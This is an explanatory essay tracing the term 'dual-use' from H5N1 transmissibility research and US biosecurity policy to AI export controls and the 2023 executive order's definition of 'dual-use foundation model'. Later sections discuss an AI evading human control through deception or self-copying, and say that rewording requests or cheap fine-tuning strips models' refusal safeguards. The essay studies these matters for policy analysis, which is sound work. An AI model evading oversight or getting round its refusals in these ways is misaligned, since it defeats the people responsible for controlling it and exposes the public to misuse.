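Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam put three mutations into an H5N1 virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times. Virologists use ferrets because the animals catch and spread flu much as people do. The resulting virus could spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages, and as few as five mutations seemed enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5 surface protein with seven genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. That hybrid also spread between ferrets, though it killed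 none of them.

Both projects fell within the Fink committee's classes on transmissibility and host range, but the security debate began only after the groups had finished their work and submitted their papers, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The government asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had never made such a recommendation before, and it had no power to enforce it. The journals were willing to consider leaving out the details if the government found a way to give the full methods to scientists who needed them.

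In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research on H5N1 transmission, which ended up lasting a year. The World Health Organization called a meeting in Geneva in February, where most participants preferred full publication after a delay. Nobody had found a workable way to share details withheld from the published papers, and export law made it harder. Under that law, a methods section that circulates only among approved readers doesn't count as published, so sending it from the United States to a laboratory in a country where H5N1 was spreading might have needed a licence.

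The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, a point on which early accounts had been unclear. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that the agenda had been designed to produce that result.

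The Dutch government then applied the older meaning of "dual-use" to Fouchier's work, saying that sending the revised manuscript to *Science*, in Washington, would be an export of dual-use technology. European Union export-control rules covered information on how to produce certain pathogens, including highly pathogenic bird flu. They made exceptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain, but Dutch officials didn't think either applied. Fouchier first said he would publish without a licence, then applied for one under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. *Science* published the paper in June.

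Erasmus took the government to court over whether, in principle, scientists need a licence to publish. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. It reasoned that the work was not purely basic research, because making a virus transmissible through the air was a practical aim, and that the paper disclosed more than earlier publications had. An appeals court annulled that judgment in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding the licence question.

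The manuscript was dual-use under both the American and Dutch systems. The American board had the expertise to judge the paper but could only advise. Dutch export officials could make it an offence to publish without a licence, under rules written mainly for trade in sensitive goods. Both systems eventually cleared the paper for publication.

### Reviews backed by grant money

On 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began, the White House issued the first government-wide policy on DURC. It kept the board's definition but raised the threshold of harm to a "significant threat with broad potential consequences". It also listed 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. The policy covered an experiment only if it used a listed agent or toxin and might produce one of seven effects, which closely followed the Fink committee's classes.

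| Policy | What it covered | Who reviewed it | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded work with the 15 agents and toxins that might produce one of the seven effects | The agency paying for the work | Conditions on the grant, or refusal to pay |
| 2014 | The same kinds of work at institutions with federal life-science funding, even if someone else paid for the project | The scientist, then a committee at the institution, then the funding agency | Possible loss of federal funding |
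| 2017 | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | A panel of the Department of Health and Human Services, before any award | The department's decision whether to fund |
| May 2024 | DURC with a longer list of agents and nine outcomes, plus pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The scientist, the institution and the funding agency, with a further departmental review for the pandemic group | Possible loss of federal funding |

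Neither mousepox virus nor poliovirus was on the 2012 list, although the Fink committee had used both as leading examples.

The 2017 policy came from a separate worry about laboratory accidents. In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu, and that October the government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review of how far an enhanced pathogen could spread and how badly it would harm people. Accidents mattered as much as attacks under this review, so intent had become less important even before officials dropped the word "dual-use".

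All four policies relied on the government's power as a funder. They did not cover a company that used only its own money and worked at its own site, though other laws, such as the rules on select agents, might. Export controls, by contrast, apply regardless of who funds the work, but they do not restrict most domestic work.

### What the framing hides

The most thorough criticism of this use of the word comes from Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, three social scientists at King's College London. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) draws on their years of attending meetings on biological weapons and on synthetic biology, which aims to make organisms as easy to engineer as machines. They argue that people who talk of dual use treat a piece of research as something a stranger can pick up and use to cause harm, and that this leaves out three things that specialists in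 the study of science consider obvious.

Making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire at the bench and can't get from a paper. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make working biological weapons despite its resources, and studies of the Soviet, American and Iraqi programmes found similar difficulties. It also takes organisation, because a weapon has to pass through research, small-scale production, large-scale production and testing, and each stage needs different experts who can work together. Some also argue that nobody can tell how dangerous a piece of research is without knowing who is using it, where and why. In 2010 the head of a DNA synthesis company told a presidential commission that his firm didn't like to work in "gray zones" when it screened orders, but he admitted under questioning that there were some.

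According to Marris and colleagues, this picture draws attention to outsiders, especially amateur "biohackers", and away from professionals. Ivins worked for the Department of Defense, so he would have passed a check on whether a customer belonged to a legitimate institution. They also note that discussions of dual use seldom mention military funding. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent $35 million on one synthetic-biology programme between 2012 and 2014 and planned to spend another $115 million by 2018. *Nature* once called the civilian gains from such research "dual use benefits", using the term in its earlier, positive sense.

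The argument about insiders is hard to rebut. The anthrax letters did more than anything else to put dual-use research on the agenda, yet the sender used a known strain and needed no new discovery. Checks on who had access to the pathogen might have stopped the attack, but reviewing experiments or papers would not have.

The evidence that policymakers ignored tacit knowledge is weaker. Marris and colleagues searched the influential reports and didn't find the phrase, but a report can discuss practical difficulty without using it. The Fink committee, for example, called the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus from purchased chemicals a laborious and difficult method that gave terrorists no technical advantage. At the time, members of Congress were criticising the journal that had published the work.

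Defenders of dual-use oversight can also accept that skill matters and still want reviews. The need for skill may be falling, because synthetic biologists are trying to reduce it. An article that Marris and colleagues quote calls the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Marris and colleagues reply that kits and online communities can't replace the skill people learn by trial and error or from a master. Even if that is true of most would-be attackers, defenders can argue that a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so one capable group might be enough to cause a disaster. The Fink committee gave a similar reason for starting with agents that replicate. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely misuse is and how soon that could change, and neither has much data because so few people have attempted it.

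The framing may also affect whether scientists cooperate. Marris and colleagues cite interviews in which British scientists were much more willing to help with biosecurity if officials treated them as "guardians" rather than "naïve dupes" who let dangerous knowledge slip out. Husbands (2014), a staff member at the National Academies, makes a milder argument in *Responsibilities or Requirements*. Security officials and diplomats naturally begin with requirements, meaning what the law says a scientist must do. Husbands would rather begin with responsibilities and treat preventing misuse as one part of responsible conduct, alongside matters such as research integrity. Husbands considers the two approaches compatible, since many laws express professional norms, and asks only which is the better place to start. Husbands's preference is a judgement from experience, and the article doesn't measure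 whether either approach changes what scientists do.

### The government drops the word

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. In notices that May and June, the NIH told researchers how it would carry out the order. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

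The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. "Dual use" appears in it only in the titles of the policies it replaces, but the seven dangerous outcomes it lists are nearly word for word the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The 2012 policy required a review and a plan to reduce the risk for an experiment that might produce one of them. Under the new policy, the government won't fund an experiment that seeks such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences".

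The change of label did not by itself turn review into prohibition. "Gain-of-function" had become a bitter political term during the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, and the administration had promised to end such research. But the new label suits a ban better, because "dual use" implies that the research has a good use for reviewers to weigh and "dangerous" does not. A footnote in the policy still instructs reviewers to weigh the possible medical benefits.

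Scientists must state in writing whether their proposed research could produce one of the outcomes. An official at their institution must certify the answer, and a committee of at least five experts must assess the risks. Research that qualifies then goes to a single national review body, which may also audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Scientists who discover that their work may qualify must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

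Funding is still the main means of enforcement, but the penalties are heavier. An institution that commits a violation can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Institutions must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a recipient who knowingly makes a false claim. According to a footnote, the government could not stop all such research by American organisations, including privately funded research, unless Congress acted.

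The policy replaces the list of agents with what it calls a "risk-based approach". It applies to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a living thing, so it now covers mousepox. Almost everything depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the result a "single, clear standard". But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to know what the government will fund. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the categories were broad enough to impede the country's response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’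 gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That article is from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, which still filed it under "Dual-Use Research".

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. NIH told researchers in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that suspended projects would stay suspended until the agency had put the policy into practice. NIH also returned to controlling materials with a notice of 13 November 2026, recorded in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes. Starting in July 2027, the notice requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy.

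The ban does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms, unless the work involves a country, institution or person "of concern". The 2023 AI order, however, had set a lower compute threshold for biological models. The science office will convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

The policy also forbids federal funding for any life-science research in a country of concern, and requires officials, including those in intelligence and health, to list the countries, institutions and people covered. Export-control officials have sorted destinations in this way since CoCom. American biosecurity policy has therefore dropped the term "dual-use", which it took from arms control, while adopting one of arms control's main methods. The export regulations have not changed and still define "dual-use".

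## How did the word reach AI policy between 2018 and 2023?

By 2018, people working on AI were using "dual-use" in both its older senses. Export-control officials were asking whether AI belonged on their control lists. Researchers who worried about criminals and terrorists were asking whether AI developers should publish so freely, and looked to biology and computer security for precedents. Some people took part in both discussions, and by 2023 the two discussions had largely merged. How the word then got into the executive order is much less clear.

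### Commerce lists AI but controls the chips

In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should control, a process ECRA had required. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 categories, including biotechnology, hypersonics and AI, and gave 11 examples of AI. Some, such as computer vision and deepfakes, had obvious security uses, but others were ordinary, such as machine translation, scheduling and game playing.

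The notice used "dual-use" once, to describe what BIS already controlled. The test for adding a technology was whether that technology was essential to national security, for example because it might help with weapons, spying or terrorism.

One reply came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. Its director, Matheny (2019), advised against most controls on AI software, except for products that authoritarian states are likely to misuse, such as tools for censorship and mass surveillance. He argued that software is easy to steal and that it would be impractical to list all the algorithms, models, "parameter weights" and datasets that make up AI. He thought careful researchers would respond to ambiguous rules by sharing too little, and that reckless ones would exploit the ambiguity. Matheny considered the machines that make AI chips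 a better target for controls, because firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made about 94 percent of chipmaking equipment.

When Commerce did control a type of AI software, it chose a very narrow one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send certain image-analysis programs anywhere except Canada. The rule covered a program only if it did all four of these things: let users pick out objects such as vehicles through a graphical interface, adjusted those examples for scale, colour and rotation, trained a neural network on them, and used the network to find similar objects by their rotational pattern.

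Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a note by trade lawyers, called this the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software. Under the deemed-export rule, an employer might need a licence to show the source code to an engineer on a work visa, even if that engineer had written it. BIS had used an older procedure for temporary controls instead of the process it opened in 2018, and the lawyers suspected it did so to act at once, because the newer process required public comment first. The control was due to last a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) extended it into a third year.

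A month after the imagery rule, Flynn (2020), another CSET researcher, developed Matheny's argument in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software, meaning the free libraries that programmers use to build AI, to a machine shop, and trained models to the specialised tools it makes. Flynn argued that controls on the libraries would hurt American researchers without stopping anyone else, because the libraries were already widely available online and the companies behind them wanted people to copy them. The government could usefully control tools with military or surveillance uses, but existing rules already covered them.

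This argument assumed that a trained model is a tool with a single purpose. That was a fair description in February 2020, but it was soon out of date. That June, OpenAI announced GPT-3, one model that could translate, answer questions and write essays. A foundation model is a finished product like Flynn's tools, but it can do almost as many jobs as the machine shop. Its developer may also want to keep it secret, so the point about free libraries doesn't necessarily apply. Flynn's advice therefore left open what to do about the kind of model that the 2023 order covered.

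In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence stated that "AI is dual-use". Congress had created the commission in the same 2018 defense bill that contained ECRA, and Matheny was a member. *Technology Protection*, a chapter of the commission's final report, presented AI's dual-use nature as a reason to be careful about controls. Many of the components that matter most to national security are also common in business, so it is hard to design a control that has much effect on a rival without high economic costs. The commission did recommend controls on chipmaking equipment, and it complained that Commerce had yet to identify a single technology under the 2018 law.

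The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) went further that October by restricting exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most advanced AI chips. It said it would refuse most licence applications for the chips. Matheny and Flynn had warned that controlling chips too early would push China to make its own. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" made it harder to tell which items were for forbidden uses. The new chip controls applied to civilian and military buyers in China alike, so the need for a licence no longer depended on the distinction behind "dual-use". BIS again avoided the 2018 process for the equipment, citing urgency.

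Four years after the notice, the United States had strict controls on AI hardware and almost none on AI models.

### Borrowing from computer security and biology

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. A year later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors included Flynn; Helen Toner, who later joined CSET; and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic.

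*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report, called AI dual-use in both senses, meaning that it could have civilian and military uses and could also serve "beneficial and harmful ends". A program that finds security holes helps attackers as well as defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers explosives. The report acknowledged that the term excludes almost nothing, since AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". It therefore considered which research called for caution and what a cautious researcher should do.

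One suggestion was to assess the risks of some research before publishing it. Another was "central access", in which customers use a model on its owner's computers without receiving the code. The owner can then limit how fast people use it and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Companies were already selling some AI services this way for commercial reasons.

Brundage and colleagues relied more on computer security than on biosecurity, although people often trace this line of thought to biosecurity. They put computer security first among their research priorities and borrowed its practice of "responsible disclosure", in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and waits for a repair before publishing. From biology they took the argument over gain-of-function research, which they considered a model of healthy debate about openness. Delaying publication can be enough for a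 software flaw, which usually becomes less dangerous once the maker repairs it. A method of making a virus more contagious has no such repair, and a language model that writes convincing frauds is closer to that case.

The report sought a "succinct and compelling" account of AI that was more balanced than either the "robot apocalypse" or the promise of an "automation boon", and it asked whether "dual-use" might be more productive. Some people in the field were therefore considering the word's rhetorical value five years before the order. The report also concentrated on deliberate harm, noting that accidental harms such as algorithmic bias had received more attention until then.

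OpenAI soon tried this kind of caution. In February, its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because of "malicious applications" and released a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a commentary on the fast.ai website, cited the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues and made a case for releasing the model.

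According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its position in May from withholding the model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that OpenAI released four sizes over nine months. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says the company had feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, but found minimal evidence of misuse. That could mean that the caution worked or that the model had never been very dangerous, and the release included no comparison to show which.

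OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over worries that had little to do with weapons. But a year later, Flynn told policymakers that the company had acted "out of dual-use concerns". Flynn used the episode to warn against export controls, since many AI researchers had objected even when a developer restricted its own work.

### What the drug-discovery experiment showed

In March 2022 Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins described the MegaSyn experiment in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They reported that the program had generated VX even though its training data didn't include VX or similar nerve agents.

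That rediscovery is good evidence that the program was searching in a dangerous direction. The total of 40,000 molecules is much weaker evidence, because it counts every prediction that scored above the team's chosen threshold. The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, or check which ones a chemist could make. It is also unclear whether new candidates would save a weapons maker much work, because recipes for effective nerve agents have existed for decades.

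Filippa Lentzos, the 2022 article's second author, had also co-written the 2014 criticism that dual-use talk ignored the practical skill weapons require. The two positions are compatible, because the article's main recommendations were that scientists think about misuse and control access to their models. It cited OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-3 as an example, so by then drug designers were borrowing precautions from language model developers.

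### "Dual use" meets "foundation model"

Researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), also from Stanford, was one of the earliest papers to pair the term with "dual use". It first appeared online in November 2022 and was revised for a conference the following August. The paper argued that a foundation model makes both harmful and beneficial systems cheaper to build. Its examples of harm were a government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents, a fighter who turns commercial drones into weapons, and someone who uses a drug-discovery model to design neurotoxins.

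They doubted that existing controls could prevent this. Export controls on chips make it harder to train a large model, but anyone with the weights can adapt it on ordinary hardware. The 2020 imagery rule didn't cover general-purpose models, and someone had already shown how to use free software to adapt one to analyse satellite pictures. Restricting access works only until the weights leak, as those of Meta's Llama model did in early 2023.

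They therefore tried to make the weights themselves harder to misuse. Their method simulates an adversary adapting the model to a harmful task, then adjusts the model so that this adaptation works poorly. In a small experiment, it largely stopped a language model from learning to identify people's gender while leaving it able to classify their professions. The "harmful dual use" they tested was closer to a privacy violation than to a weapon.

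Henderson and colleagues drew on both the export-control literature and the work on malicious use, but changed some of the claims they used. They cited Flynn as an opponent of export controls on general-purpose foundation models, but Flynn had written about software libraries, eighteen months before the term "foundation model" existed. They also cited Flynn in support of controls on AI chips, which Flynn had called "not yet a promising target".

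Putting the two terms together didn't settle what "dual use" meant. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) later applied the civilian-or-military sense to the same models. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, asked whether one country could tell if another was using a model for its economy or its armed forces. That question has little to do with private fraudsters, who would be a central case for Henderson and colleagues.

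In May 2023, two researchers at a French government laboratory, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), proposed importing the biosecurity rules more directly. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they chose the biological sense of "dual use" over the civilian-or-military one and argued that research on powerful language models should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). They then rewrote the seven categories of dangerous experiment for language models.

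Some of Grinbaum and Adomaitis's translations from biology to language models are strained. They match experiments that make a pathogen more harmful with persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and experiments that defeat a vaccine with the failure of watermarks and fact-checking tools to keep up with AI-generated text. A biologist can often say in advance whether an experiment is meant to defeat a vaccine, but almost any improvement to a language model could make its text harder to detect. The biological definition used "of concern" to pick out a small part of the field, whereas this version would cover most work on leading models.

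They also valued the label because they hoped it would influence public debate and make politicians more aware of how AI could change society. The White House order has no equivalent of their seven categories, so there is little sign that its drafters used the paper.

### Weapons tests and company promises

By then AI companies were testing whether their models could help people develop weapons. In March 2023, seven months before the order, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the risks of its new model. It defined dual-use potential in terms of commercial and military or proliferation applications, much as an export-control official might, and described tests in four "dual-use domains": nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone wouldn't enable someone to build such a weapon but could make relevant information easier to find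 than a search engine did. The report combined the vocabulary of export control with the fear of individual attackers that had driven biosecurity.

In June a group at MIT published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, which described a class exercise. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pathogens that could cause a pandemic and how someone might obtain them. The chatbots answered many of the questions, but the exercise had no comparison group that used only a search engine. In July Anthropic reported that its staff and biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models and had sometimes received expert-level information. It published few details, so outsiders couldn't judge how much the answers would have helped.

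Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, described this work to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He said that current models could supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two or three years. The tests were stronger evidence for his claim about current models than for his forecast. In January 2024, after Biden had signed the order, the think tank RAND reported an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a chatbot. The teams with chatbots did not produce measurably better plans.

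Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to protect unreleased model weights. In a later revision of their paper, Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote OpenAI's version, which included checking whether a system could "lower barriers to entry" for biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They consider these concerns typical of dual-use research.

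Three months later, the order's definition used almost the same words about barriers to such weapons. But the July commitments had described the models by comparison with the "industry frontier". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a much-discussed paper that Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published the same month, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models whose abilities could seriously threaten public safety. Most of the idea behind the order's category was therefore in place by July under the name "frontier".

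Export-control specialists also returned to the question of software in 2023, when Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf of CSET proposed using "catch-all" controls, which depend on the buyer or the purpose, to keep models such as GPT-4 out of weapons programmes. Wolf had been one of the lawyers who explained the imagery rule in 2020. The trade newsletter WTTL reported that they highlighted the technology's dual-use nature. Their approach was narrower than controlling AI software in general, and Matheny and Flynn had also preferred controls on particular users and uses.

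### Who put the phrase into the order?

No published account names the person who chose "dual-use foundation model". Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the White House's work on AI, and many officials and agencies contributed to the order.

Politico published the most specific reporting on outside influence. In December 2023 it said that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, especially the reporting duties for the most powerful models. Its sources were an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. A RAND spokesman confirmed that staff had helped, including Jeff Alstott, a scientist who had earlier worked in the White House. The spokesman described this as part of RAND's ordinary research and advice to government.

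Politico also drew attention to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023. The foundation had long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI and biology, and had provided most of the money to start CSET. Matheny, CSET's first director, worked in the Biden White House before becoming head of RAND in 2022. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, who led technology policy at the National Security Council, had also worked at CSET.

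These people and their colleagues had been reading each other's work for years. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) thanked Brundage, Flynn, Matheny, Toner and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for their comments on *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the government's tools for influencing AI. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the review, later served on the National Security Council staff. Anderljung and two other co-authors later helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*.

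The record indicates that RAND staff helped write the reporting duties, and that a small group of people who shared some funders was well placed to influence the order. It doesn't show that any of them proposed the word "dual-use" or that a funder asked for it. An acknowledgement in a paper shows only that someone commented on a draft. The group also had no single position on export controls, and its best-known early advice was to leave most AI software uncontrolled.

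There are at least two other plausible explanations. Commerce was going to collect the companies' reports, and its officials used "dual-use" every day, so the word could have come from them. Or the drafters may not have thought much about the word. By 2023 a national commission, OpenAI and several groups of academics had applied it to AI, so a drafter who wanted to signal a security concern could have picked it up from many places. An unplanned choice seems slightly more likely than a deliberate one because it requires fewer assumptions, but the public evidence can't rule out either.

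Early drafts and comments from the agencies that reviewed them could settle the matter. Presidential records generally stay closed to freedom-of-information requests for five years after a president leaves office, which for Biden means until January 2030.

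## What exactly was a "dual-use foundation model"?

Section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) legally defined a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that met five conditions. It was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and could be applied in a wide range of contexts. It also performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to the country.

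### Size and generality

"Broad data" means material from many sources and subjects, though the order sets no minimum amount. Self-supervised training takes the correct answers from the data itself, so nobody has to label it by hand. With text, a program hides the next word, compares the model's prediction with it and adjusts the weights. The word "generally" allows for models whose developers also used other methods.

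These conditions, along with wide applicability, closely follow the definition Stanford researchers gave when they introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. Export control and biosecurity had no similar conditions because both dealt with goods or experiments that an official could describe one at a time, whereas a general model has no single purpose to describe.

The drafters added the size requirement themselves. AI researchers use "foundation model" without any minimum size, according to the *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department office that had to report to the President on these models. The minimum works like a performance limit on the Commerce Control List.

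The threshold of "tens of billions" of parameters is vague, though. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA interpreted it as ten billion. NTIA admitted that many highly capable models with public weights were smaller than that, and warned that better designs and training methods were letting small models match what had once taken more than ten billion parameters.

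### Serious risk

The last condition, which is supposed to separate dangerous models from merely large ones, concerns risks to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". This wording appears in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001's definition of critical infrastructure, which the order cites a few lines earlier. It does not come from export controls or biosecurity.

ECRA's definition of "dual-use" covers items with military or other sensitive applications, regardless of how serious those applications are. Section 3(k) requires a serious risk, which brings it closer to the biosecurity definition of dual use research of concern (DURC). Its phrase "easily modified" also excludes remote dangers, much as "directly misapplied" does in the DURC definition.

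But DURC covers only what a reviewer could have "reasonably anticipated", and section 3(k) has no such limit. A model that could design a toxin would have been a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had no idea it could do so. The definition resembles export control in this way, because export control classifies an item regardless of what its maker intended.

| Part of section 3(k) | Nearest match in export control | Nearest match in DURC policy |
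|---|---|---|
| Broad data and self-supervision | None | None |
| Tens of billions of parameters | Performance limits in control-list entries | The 2012 list of 15 agents and toxins |
| Wide range of contexts | Civilian applications, loosely | Research done for good ends, loosely |
| Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Military, terrorism, mass-destruction-weapon or law-enforcement applications | Significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or security |
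| Easily modified | None in the definition | "Directly misapplied" |
| Help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Mass-destruction-weapon and terrorism applications | Misuse of biology by individuals or states |
| Powerful offensive cyber operations | Military applications, if a state is the attacker | None |
| Evasion of human control | None | None in the definition, though the 2017 policy covered accidents |

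The last three rows are the order's examples of dangerous tasks. The order introduces them with "such as", so officials could have counted other tasks too.

The CBRN example is a model that makes it substantially easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons. Of the three groups imagined earlier with access to MegaSyn, the cult fits this best. The government weapons laboratory doesn't fit, because its staff are experts. CoCom worried about the opposite case, a hostile state with capable engineers. In this example, the drafters shared the biologists' focus on non-experts and took only the list of weapons from arms control.

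The example also covers more than information. A model that outputs a recipe helps with design, but a weapon-maker must still make or obtain the material. NTIA observed that design may not be the hardest part, since producing a pathogen or chemical agent takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Marris and colleagues had made a similar argument about tacit knowledge ten years earlier.

The example on cyber operations required "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets, so a program that finds flaws in one company's software wouldn't qualify. Of the three examples, this one best fits the ordinary idea of dual use, because attackers and defenders can use the same ability.

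### A danger without a user

The remaining example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". NTIA took this to mean that the AI system itself escapes control, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself, but the wording could also describe a criminal who uses a model to hide from regulators.

On that reading, the example has little to do with dual use. Every older sense of the term involves a person or state with a purpose. If a model deceives the company that built it, it is malfunctioning, perhaps very dangerously, but nobody is putting it to a second use. The closest precedent is a virus escaping from a laboratory, which American biosecurity policy covered from 2017 under its rules on enhanced pathogens rather than as DURC.

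The example came from research on AI safety. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* had listed similar dangerous abilities, including helping non-experts with weapons, conducting offensive cyber operations and evading human control through deception. It also listed personalised disinformation, which the order doesn't. The drafters therefore seem to have taken a list others had drawn up for "frontier" models and labelled it "dual-use", whether or not every item suited the label.

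In 2024 NTIA called loss of control an "as-yet speculative" risk and declined to discuss it at length, reasoning that AI agents of the time couldn't carry out complex or open-ended tasks by themselves. That was a reasonable description of those agents, but NTIA gave readers no way to tell when the risk would stop being speculative.

### Why safeguards made no difference

A model met the definition even if its developer sold it with technical safeguards against misuse. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explained why in the center's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, he wrote, while modifying one may cost a few hundred. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a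 little more training can remove the refusals.

Some users don't need to retrain the model. The government's AI Safety Institute later wrote that models that decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rewords the request. It made sense to classify a model by its underlying capabilities, as the Bucy task force had wanted to do with exports.

Instead of blocking a dangerous ability, a developer could try to avoid creating it by leaving dangerous biological data out of the training material. If the resulting model couldn't help with a weapon, it might not meet the definition, depending on how easily someone could add the missing knowledge later. The order doesn't define "easily" or specify whether the test is what a customer could do or what a thief with a copy of the weights could do.

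Being in the category mainly meant a duty to report, so it was less harsh on careful companies than it might seem, even though no safeguard could take a model out of it. The reports were to include the company's safety measures, but as Scharre noted, the order had no provision for cases where officials found those measures inadequate.

### The thresholds, worked through

The White House wanted to know about training before it began, when there was no model to test yet. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for reporting, and it set interim conditions itself. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23, and any computing cluster above a certain speed.

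Engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the computer produces a prediction using about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

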